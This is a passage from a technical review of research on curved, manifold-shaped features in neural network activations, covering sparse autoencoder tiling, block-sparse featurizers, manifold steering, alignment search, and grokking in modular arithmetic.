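One alternative is to group latents with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did when they found the calendar features in GPT-2, but this can miss latents that belong to the same manifold. Latents that act as axes for a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile distant parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, but cosine similarity didn't. The test was very small, though, and a simpler measure, how often one latent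 fires when another does, worked about as well as Ising couplings.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from a whole SAE for Llama. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which arranges scientific text by how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is.

The couplings alone can't show that a group of latents forms a curve. Twelve unrelated month directions would exclude one another just as twelve tiles do, because a text that mentions one month usually doesn't mention the others. The principal component check rejects the unrelated directions because their scores vary equally in eleven dimensions. But it would also reject a perfectly shattered loop with one latent per month, because its scores would be the same as theirs. Only the latents' directions distinguish the two cases, so they are still needed after the couplings have found a group.

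Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of regrouping a workaround. A latent that responds to several things at once makes the couplings less clear, and a diluted manifold doesn't form a clean group.

### Where the latents go as an SAE grows

Tiling would be a minor nuisance if each manifold used up a few dozen latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when it could get much worse. They treat an SAE's $N$ latents as a budget. The SAE assigns $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which appears in a share $p_i$ of inputs and causes a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it does. Training then minimises

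$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that every latent serves a single feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out absorption.

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and an SAE with $N$ latents finds the $N$ most common features. A manifold is different, because more tiles may keep lowering the loss. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The most common one is a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and all the others are single directions. An extra latent on the manifold reduces the loss in proportion to $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$. If the SAE spends it on the $j$-th feature instead, the reduction is in proportion to $j^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best allocation these are equal, so

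$$n = \left(\beta\, j^{\,1+\alpha}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the overall power of $j$ is greater than 1. The number of latents representing the manifold then grows faster than the number of features found, until it includes nearly all latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with 100 million latents would find only about 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues got the same number from a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the manifold soon has enough latents and the rest go to new features.

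Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions, the loss fell very slowly as they added latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05, and was still falling at 10,000 latents. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had learned one latent for each end of each axis instead of tiles.

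This second result is reassuring because real features also vary in strength, which is why Engels and colleagues described the months as a cone. The count latents in Haiku don't suggest runaway growth in the number of latents used for one curve either. A crosscoder with 10 million latents used about ten for a curve in six dimensions, although these do tile the curve.

Estimates of $\alpha$ are much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly firing rates fall from common latents to rare ones in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so −0.74 gives an $\alpha$ of −0.26, and no manifold could then absorb most of the latents. Tiling also changes how often latents fire, so firing rates may be a poor guide to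 how often features occur.

Another way to test whether an SAE tiles a curved feature with many latents is to check how close together the latents' directions are. If an SAE put 1,000 latents on a flat circle, neighbours would be 0.36 degrees apart. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, few latents had a neighbour nearly that close, and where they checked the closest pairs in one SAE, the neighbour never fired. It therefore seems unlikely that these SAEs tile a simple circle with so many latents. A curve that bends through many dimensions could still hold many latents without crowding them.

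### Curvature across layers

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for signs of curvature in how well SAEs reconstruct different layers. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and described the reconstruction error in each layer as

$$L(n) = A\, n^{-r} + B$$

where $n$ is the number of latents, $r$ is the rate at which a larger dictionary helps, and $B$ is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. For each layer they also measured the intrinsic dimension of the activations and their curvature, meaning how far nearby activations depart from a flat patch.

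Larger dictionaries helped less in layers with more curvature. In the 9-billion-parameter model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in $r$ between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. Both measures change with depth, so the researchers held out blocks of neighbouring layers to check whether depth was the real cause. Either measure predicted $r$ in the held-out layers better than any curve fitted to depth.

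Curvature and intrinsic dimension are correlated in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues used 150 artificial manifolds to separate their effects. Among those with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in $r$ and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary size, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. SAEs reconstructed the perfectly flat manifolds almost without error.

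The Gemma results have some weaknesses. Most layers have SAEs of only two common sizes, which isn't enough to estimate $B$, so the main analysis sets it to zero. $B$ could be estimated at six layers, and it was higher in the more curved ones. The larger and smaller SAEs also trained on different amounts of data.

More importantly, a layer could score high on curvature without containing a single curved feature. Zaher and colleagues measure all the activations in a layer together, and each activation combines many features. Even if every feature is straight, the set of activations isn't flat, because different features are active in different activations.

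Error is unavoidable only when a curved manifold bends through more dimensions than the active latents can span. Two axes can reconstruct a circle exactly, for example, if their scores can be negative. Zaher and colleagues explain the remaining error in the same way, so their "wall" depends on the sparsity limit as well as the manifold's shape.

### Blocks in place of single directions

Instead of single directions, an SAE can store points on the manifold as landmarks and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this fails when several manifolds are active at once, because each landmark has to represent a combination. For twelve months and a hundred years, the SAE would need landmarks for up to 1,200 combinations such as "March 1987", and none would lie on the loop of months or the curve of years.

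Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use small subspaces instead. Their block-sparse featurizer divides its dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions each, and minimises

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_g z_g D_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of blocks with } z_g \ne 0)$$

where $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ scores, which can be negative. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and the direction of $z_g$ shows where on the manifold the activation lies. The penalty counts active blocks and ignores how many scores in a block are non-zero. One block of two directions therefore reconstructs a circle exactly at a cost of $\lambda$, which is less than the cost of tiling it.

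No efficient method finds the exact minimum in general, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations. Two keep the $k$ blocks with the longest score vectors and differ in how they compute the scores. The third shortens every block's score vector by a fixed amount and drops the blocks whose vectors reach zero.

On artificial sums of manifolds, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of the manifold it matched, compared with 53% for an SAE latent. This comparison favors the block, because a single direction can't reproduce more than half the variance of a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made the comparison fairer by also grouping the SAE's latents after training. Their data had 128 features in 128 dimensions, with four features active in each sample. Half the features were lines, and the other half were curved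 or flat shapes of two or more dimensions.

| Method | Variance recovered, features independent | Variance recovered, features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 36% | 36% |
| SAE latents grouped by principal components of their scores | 60% | 41% |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 65% | 59% |
| Blocks | 77% | 77% |

Grouping closes much of the gap when features occur independently. It does worse when some features tend to occur together, because latents from different features then fire together. The Ising method may have the same problem, since it also uses firing patterns.

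Blocks have worked well on image models. Fel and colleagues trained them on DINOv3, a model that learns from unlabelled images, and calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Some of those bits record which blocks or latents are active. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while identifying 48 separate latents out of 24,576 takes about 497, although both give the decoder 48 scores because each block has three directions. Blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest bits in total. When each block could use up to 16 directions, the average block still used only about three.

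They also revisited a well-known group of neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that respond to curved lines at different orientations. Each neuron, and each SAE latent trained on the same layer, covers a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covered the full range. Within that block, 59% of the variance followed a wave that repeats once per full turn, and another 30% followed waves that repeat two or three times. Together these waves form a closed loop with ripples, much like those in language models.

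Almost all the evidence for blocks comes from image models and artificial data. Fel and colleagues suspect that simple blocks would suit language poorly, because the right unit may be hierarchical or change over time. Other researchers have proposed SAEs with multi-dimensional units for language models, but the best results for blocks may not carry over to those models.

### Curved features, poor settings and training

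The fragmentation in Llama has two possible explanations. An SAE's linear latents may be unable to represent a curved feature in one piece, or they may just need the right number of latents and the right limit on how many are active.

The second reading has some support. In Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data, how much the SAEs captured depended on the limit on active latents. Michaud and colleagues' SAEs learned axes once the features varied in strength. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues tried two dictionary sizes and only a fourfold range of limits. Nobody knows how many features are active on a typical token, so 64 latents may be too many or too few. But it would be hard to find one limit that suits every feature, because a line segment needs one latent, a torus needs four, and there is no way to tell in advance which an SAE will encounter.

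Jerpelea and Ananthram's results are a problem for both readings. They set up the blocks to match the known number of features in their data, the number active at once, and the dimensions each needed, but some features still split across two blocks. Using half or twice as many blocks didn't help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. Curvature didn't predict which features would split. A single block almost always recovered a sphere or helix, but whether it recovered a flat disk depended on the random seed.

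Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that the problem arises during training. Two blocks begin to learn the same feature at about the same time, and each then improves on the samples where it is active. The blocks diverge until each represents a different part of the feature, and by then removing either one would raise the loss. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand this process, but they used it to design a fix in which blocks with overlapping subspaces compete, so that only one of them can be active on a given sample. If two blocks keep competing and become similar enough, the one that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on the correlated data, without changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active blocks.

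## Whether the network uses the curved shape

Blocks and latents describe what an activation contains, but not what later layers do with it. If moving an activation within the plane that holds the circle of months changes the answer, the network uses that plane. But it could still be using the twelve positions as separate signals, without using the circle they form. To show that the shape matters, researchers have to test how the network responds to activations that ordinary inputs rarely produce, such as those between the months or inside the circle.

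Many interventions swap one natural value for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. Steering experiments also visit the points in between.

### How a straight line leaves a curve

To steer a model, researchers usually add a vector to its activations as it runs. The vector is often the difference between two averages, such as the average activation for September minus the average for June. If June is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and September is 90 degrees away at (0, 1), adding half the difference moves June to (0.5, 0.5). That point is inside the circle, $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ from the centre. The midpoint between June and December is the centre itself. The midpoint between June and July is 0.97 from the centre, so short steps barely leave the circle.

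Moving an activation off the circle doesn't necessarily change the network's answer. If the next layer scores each month by a dot product, then along a straight line from June to September the highest-scoring month is still June, then July, August and September, though by smaller margins than on the circle. If the twelve months instead have perpendicular directions, the halfway point is half June and half September. July and August score zero, so the answer jumps from June to September.

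### Manifold steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight lines with curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which letter comes four after M. They averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth curve through these averages in the answers' known order, and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities.

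Manifold steering replaces the activation with points along the first curve. The researchers tried 50 points between each pair of answers, on 16 prompts, and did the same along straight lines. Probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday on the curve from Monday to Thursday, but on straight lines it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that the straight path for weekdays also produced tokens that aren't days.

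To measure how natural an output $p$ is, Wurgaft and colleagues take its distance to the nearest point $q$ on the curve of ordinary outputs:

$$d(p) = \min_q \Big(-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}\Big)$$

If $p$ is split evenly between Monday and Thursday and the nearest $q$ is certain of Monday, the distance is $-\log 0.71 \approx 0.35$. The energy of a path is the sum of these distances along it. Another check was whether distances between activations match distances along the output curve.

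| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line | Correlation with output distance, curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, the straight lines had 2.8 times the energy of the curves. This is good evidence that a path through natural activations is a better way to step through ordered answers. It is weaker evidence that the model uses a circle, because twelve perpendicular vectors, one for each month, would give much the same results. The curve passes through the average activation for each month, and inserting that average should produce that month whatever the shape. Perpendicular vectors would also produce the jumps seen on the straight lines. A curve through these vectors in calendar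 order would have twelve equal steps, as would a curve through twelve outputs that each put all their probability on a different month. The correlation between distances along the two curves would therefore be exactly 1.

The straight-line correlations are more informative. If the weekdays were perpendicular, all the straight-line distances would be equal and couldn't correlate with the outputs. In Llama the correlation is 0.89, so the weekdays are arranged in order. The ages, with a correlation of 0.36, look more like a curve that bends through many dimensions. It would also help to compare the smooth curve with straight segments from each average to the next. If the segments did equally well, only the averages would matter.

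Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose outputs along the output curve and searched a 32-dimensional subspace for activations that produce them. The paths they found matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines had an $R^2$ of 0.23 to 0.42. Many activations can give the same output, so the search could have ended up elsewhere. But activations that produce "Tuesday" will probably lie near Tuesday's average whether or not the network uses the curve.

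Layer 28 is also close to the output, and the activations there are grouped by the answer the model is about to give. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only final answers, not intermediate steps. A curve of answers at layer 28 is compatible with the base-10 adder the same model uses at layer 18.

Two other experiments extend the method. In one, the prompt is a random walk over arbitrary words placed on a 5 × 5 grid. The researchers fitted a surface to the activations and could move the predicted position along one axis without changing the other. This arrangement can't have come from training text, so the model must have built it from the prompt. In the other experiment, a small network predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line produced a blurred car in the middle of the path, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. Distances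 along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, but the correlation is weak evidence here because the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from distances between activations.

Manifold steering needs someone to supply the values and their order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the activation manifold from data with an autoencoder, but still scores paths against the same kind of output curve.

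### Steering an estimate

There are only seven weekdays, so at most points on a path between them the model has no obvious right answer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a continuous quantity instead, giving Llama 3.2 1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

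They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Going halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 gave the right mean but a much wider distribution. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

This is a better test because it checks a second quantity that the steering was meant to leave alone. But the curve by itself doesn't explain why the straight line failed. The intervention was at the last layer, after which the model's log-probabilities are linear in the activation, apart from a rescaling and a constant. Averaging the log-probabilities of two exact normal distributions with means 300 and 700 gives

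$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} + \frac{(x-700)^2}{2\cdot 100^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2 \cdot 100^2} + \text{constant}$$

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, just as intended. The rescaling should only make it narrower. So the extra width probably comes from the ways in which Llama's output differs from an exact normal distribution, perhaps in the tails.

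Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes for different values of the mean. The probes were 87% accurate at layer 0 and 99% at layer 15, but a probe trained on two neighbouring values performed badly on values further along the curve. Steering along a single direction taken from the probes again widened the distribution. Steering worked along a path that changed direction as the mean increased, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

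One of their results poses a problem for the manifold view. They tried to rebuild the surface covering all combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding a point on one curve to a point on the other, but this failed. An additive mixture can include the surface only if it treats mean and standard deviation together as a single two-dimensional feature.

### Distributed alignment search

Researchers can search for the part of an activation that controls the answer without first choosing a shape. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this with the patching formula that Feucht and colleagues used. Suppose the base prompt is "17 + 14 =" and a donor prompt has the answer 52. DAS replaces the base activation's component in some subspace with the donor's, then measures the new probability of 52. It adjusts the subspace to raise that probability, keeping the model's weights fixed, and repeats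 this over many pairs of prompts. The final score is the share of new pairs for which the model outputs the donor's full answer.

DAS assumes that the subspace is flat, but not that the numbers are arranged in any particular way inside it. It can therefore show whether the network uses the circles found in number representations in its computation.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used DAS on Gemma 4 12B, which accepts both text and images. At layer 43 of 48, they found 22-dimensional subspaces where swaps gave the donor's answer 69% to 86% of the time. Gemma's activations for sums and differences also form a clear circle arranged by last digit from about layer 38. To test whether the models use such circles, they ranked the directions within the DAS subspace by how closely they align with the Fourier planes, in both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B.

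| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the DAS subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Effect recovered by the 11 directions closest to the Fourier planes | about 84% | about 23% |
| Effect recovered by the rest alone | little | about 7% |
| Moving along the Fourier planes gives the intended number | 52% | about 5% (near chance) |

Juan and colleagues conclude that Fourier geometry is a sign of numerical structure, but that the model doesn't necessarily compute with it. Gemma is the clearest case so far, with a circle that is easy to plot but has little effect on the answer.

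The comparison between 84% and 23% is somewhat unfair to Gemma, since 11 directions make up over two-thirds of Llama's subspace but only half of Gemma's. Even the closest directions are also not very close to the Fourier planes, with an average squared cosine of 13% in Llama and 3% in Gemma. The last row of the table avoids both problems, and Juan and colleagues found the same failure in Gemma at several layers and token positions.

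Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, which may be part of the explanation. Juan and colleagues split the 22 dimensions into 9 that the output layer uses to distinguish the ten digits and 13 that it can't use. Swapping the 9 set the first digit with a probability of 95%. Swapping the 13 between answers that share a first digit, such as 52 and 57, kept that digit the same and changed the next one in 78% of cases. A full answer needs both parts, which could be why half the subspace recovers so little on its own.

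The same experiments give some support to a geometric view that doesn't depend on circles. A subspace learned from written sums and reused on pictures of sums, or the reverse, recovered 53% of the effect on average. After a rotation and a uniform rescaling, it recovered 91%. The differences between numbers therefore keep nearly the same arrangement in text and images but point in different directions, which a description that gives a number such as 52 one fixed direction would miss.

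### Steering with one vector

Adding a single vector to a network's activations often changes its behaviour in the expected way, as with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found and the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that steering in a straight line is appropriate when a concept lies along a direction. They cite a result by Bigelow and others that, in such cases, the concept's log-probability rises linearly with steering strength.

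SAEs are one way to find such vectors, but simpler methods can do better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. One of the simpler methods, difference-in-means, uses the difference between two averages as its vector, as Arditi and colleagues did. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent response without the concept scored zero.

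In *AxBench*, prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAE latents did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detecting concepts. But ReFT-r1, the only internal method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning, also adds one learned vector per concept. The results are therefore evidence against steering with SAE latents, but not against steering with directions in general.

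The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the other methods learned each vector from up to 144 labelled examples, whereas the SAE relied on an automatic description of each latent. If the description is wrong, steering with the latent will fail even if the latent corresponds to something real. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled text from Stack Exchange forums and *AxBench*'s ratings on Gemma 2 9B to argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The ranking may therefore depend on the concepts and on how researchers choose latents for them.

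These benchmarks don't compare directions with curves. Most of their concepts are either present or absent, which suits a direction, while the experiments on manifold steering use values with a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues say it is still untested whether refusal or sycophancy has a geometry that one could steer along.

### How many directions affect the output

Low-dimensional features don't imply that a whole layer works in a few dimensions. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tried to measure how many directions in a layer affect the output at all. Let $J(x)$ hold the rate at which each output score changes with each coordinate of the activation. They average $J(x)^\top J(x)$ over many texts, take its eigenvalues as shares $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and define the causal dimensionality as

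$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If 100 directions mattered equally and the others not at all, $\kappa$ would be 100.

For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the estimate of $\kappa$ is about 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions. It is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions in the space. Computing $\kappa$ directly would take about 2,300 backward passes per text, so it was extrapolated from a curve fitted to the number of SAE latents with a noticeable effect on the output in SAEs of different sizes. A different measure of how widely the effects are spread gave about 280.

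The counts themselves are more reliable. When the SAE grew from 16,384 to about a million latents, the number that fired regularly grew 15.6 times, but the number above the threshold for affecting the output grew only 4.35 times. That could mean that larger SAEs mostly add latents the model doesn't use. Tiling and splitting could also produce the gap, since the score is an average over texts. If ten narrow latents replace a broad one, each may fall below the threshold even if it is decisive when it fires. (Sarkar and Deka also report exactly 328 such latents in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but they set the threshold separately for each model to select the top 2% of 16,384 latents, so the numbers had to match.)

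In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, the region closest to the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions. The rest of the residual stream was only weakly aligned with the next token, but disrupting it still damaged the output. Similarly, Juan and colleagues' 13 hidden dimensions have almost no effect on the current digit but a large effect on the next. Most of the steering experiments measure only the effect on the next token, so they can miss much of what an activation does.

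### When the map can fit anything

DAS searches only for flat subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why extending the search to curved ones is risky. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers map its activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable, map back, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions researchers can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

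Roughly, this works because different inputs usually produce different activations. A flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation and assign it the value the algorithm would compute. After the swap, the map can return an activation that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

They showed that this also happens in practice. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With non-linear maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and 100% of the swaps succeeded. They also matched it to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Simpler maps were enough as training went on, so the complexity of the map still carries some information. But they know of no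 principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

People who favour directions usually reply by allowing only linear maps, as DAS does. This blocks the construction, but it also rules out some representations that networks do learn, such as the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks.

Wurgaft and colleagues allow curved maps, but only if researchers fit them to activations from ordinary inputs and use the position along the curve as the variable. This prevents researchers from adjusting the fit to make interventions succeed. But the restriction is loose, because a smooth curve can pass through any set of points in any order. A curve could connect the months' average activations in alphabetical order, and steering along it would probably produce April, August and December in turn. Evidence that the network uses the calendar curve therefore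 requires that steering along it work better than steering along the alphabetical curve at points between the months, where only the curve's shape guides the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a control of this kind when they fitted a helix to shuffled numbers.

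## Training on small arithmetic tasks

Small transformers that learn modular addition are useful for studying how training produces circles and latents, because researchers know which algorithm the networks end up with. They can also save copies of a network during training, which helps because the finished network reveals little about how its circles and latents formed. Some studies track the circles of numbers as they form, while others track the path of the weights. The work on weights has led to a claim that training takes place on a low-dimensional manifold that SAEs miss.

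### Grokking

A network that learns modular addition often memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but it did poorly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

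The network appears to learn addition around epoch 10,000. To check this, Nanda and colleagues first worked out the finished network's algorithm, which rotates positions on circles and uses five of the 56 possible frequencies. They then split the network's output scores from earlier stages of training into waves that depend on the two inputs. This gave them two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually while accuracy stays flat.

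Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves for $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with its circles alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should spread across all the frequencies, so removing these five barely raises the loss of a network that memorises, but sharply raises the loss of one that uses the circles.

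| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls with the training loss | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually relies more on the circles, even for pairs it has already memorised. Test accuracy jumps later, when the memorised part fades.

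A toy calculation shows how accuracy can lag so far behind. Suppose that on an unfamiliar pair, the memorising part of the network adds random numbers with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the 113 answers. The largest of these numbers is typically about 5, so if the circles add 3 to the right answer's score, a wrong answer usually still scores highest. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the largest is about 1.3, and the same addition of 3 nearly always gives the right answer the highest score. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, can cause this fall. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the memorising part shrinks once the circles are complete.

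Nanda and colleagues also checked that the circles account for nearly all of the trained network's ability. When they kept only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the loss halved. When they removed those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing. This result can be described equally well in terms of ten directions or five circles.

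Researchers can't use the two measures until they have the finished network, because they need it to know which frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures by analyzing the final mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say their measures can't predict when a network will grok.

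Networks can also learn circles without the delay. With enough training data, their networks did well on the test set soon after doing well on the training set. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks didn't grok. Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. From this explanation they correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

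### Why training finds circles

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) examines why training finds the circles that can solve modular addition. It starts from a network that has already memorised its training data and simulates shrinking the weights while the training loss stays at exactly zero. The network began to generalise after about 1,000 steps. Its Fourier features became more equal in size and moved into perpendicular planes, as they would if the numbers lay on several separate circles of the same size. In this simulation, the pressure towards small weights is enough to produce the circles.

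*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training. This fits the finished network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where 433 of the 512 neurons each got most of their activity from a single frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the frequencies from the training data alone, by working out which terms dominate the gradient. Karkada and colleagues made the same kind of argument for the months, where a symmetry in the data leads to waves in the representation.

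The timing seems to hold for other moduli. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), a transformer trained to add modulo 197 developed a few dominant frequencies in its token embeddings during grokking. So training produces the circles in these networks, and researchers can watch them form in the activations and the embeddings.

### The execution manifold

The second line of work tracks how the weights change during training. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) uses a harder version of the addition task. Each input has 32 tokens, including special tokens that mark one to six of the values. The model must add only the marked values, modulo 8 or 16.

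Most of the models had attention layers but no MLP layers, and used vectors of width 128. Xu saved their weights every 100 steps and ran PCA separately on the snapshots of each attention matrix. Each snapshot is a point in a space of 128 × 128 = 16,384 dimensions, but about three to five components captured 90% of the variance across the snapshots. Xu calls the subspace spanned by these components the "execution manifold" and argues that the core computation takes place in it.

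The number of components was similar across random seeds and stable as the number of marked values rose to six. The subspace pointed in a different direction for each seed. In preliminary experiments, multiplication needed slightly more components, four to six.

Xu also measured how much the order of training updates matters. Start from weights $\theta$ and take one step on batch A and then one on batch B, or the same two in reverse. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients, $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives, and $\eta$ is the step size, the two results differ by approximately

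$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

This difference is zero where the loss has no curvature. More than 92% of it lay outside the execution manifold. Xu suggests that the extra dimensions absorb interference between updates while the computation develops undisturbed.

The 92% figure means little by itself, because a random vector lies almost entirely outside any small subspace. If $K$ is the dimension of the subspace and $P$ is the number of parameters, only about $\sqrt{K/P}$ of the vector's length falls inside. For 24 dimensions out of 290,000, that's 0.9%. Xu also made the right comparison, which is with a random subspace. The execution manifold contained about ten times as much of the order effect as a random subspace early in training, and about twice as much late in training. This supports the opposite conclusion, that updates interfere with each other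 more inside the subspace than chance would predict.

In models with added MLP layers, the weights no longer settled into three or four dimensions, and the models generalised less well with the same amount of training. Xu takes this as a sign that attention-only models learn more cleanly. But standard language models have MLP layers, so the low-dimensional result may not apply to them.

### How a random walk looks in PCA

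"Manifold" is a loose term for what Xu found. PCA can only return flat subspaces, so the number of components, three to five, measures the training path's embedding dimension. The path's intrinsic dimension is 1 whatever the network learns, because the training step alone determines a point's position on it.

Even a random walk, which has no structure because every step goes in a new random direction, has a low embedding dimension, so finding one is less surprising than it sounds. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analyzed what PCA does to such walks in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, different steps are nearly perpendicular, but the positions after 10 and 12 steps are still close together because they share the first 10 steps. In general, if every step has length one, the dot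 product of the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is roughly the smaller of $s$ and $t$.

The eigenvectors of this table of dot products are waves over time, much like the waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for months and years. The slowest wave has by far the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues fall in proportion to $1/k^2$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of variance that component $k$ explains is

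$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component explains 61% of the variance, and six components explain more than 90%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so these percentages are the same for a walk in 16,384 dimensions or a billion. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formula with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

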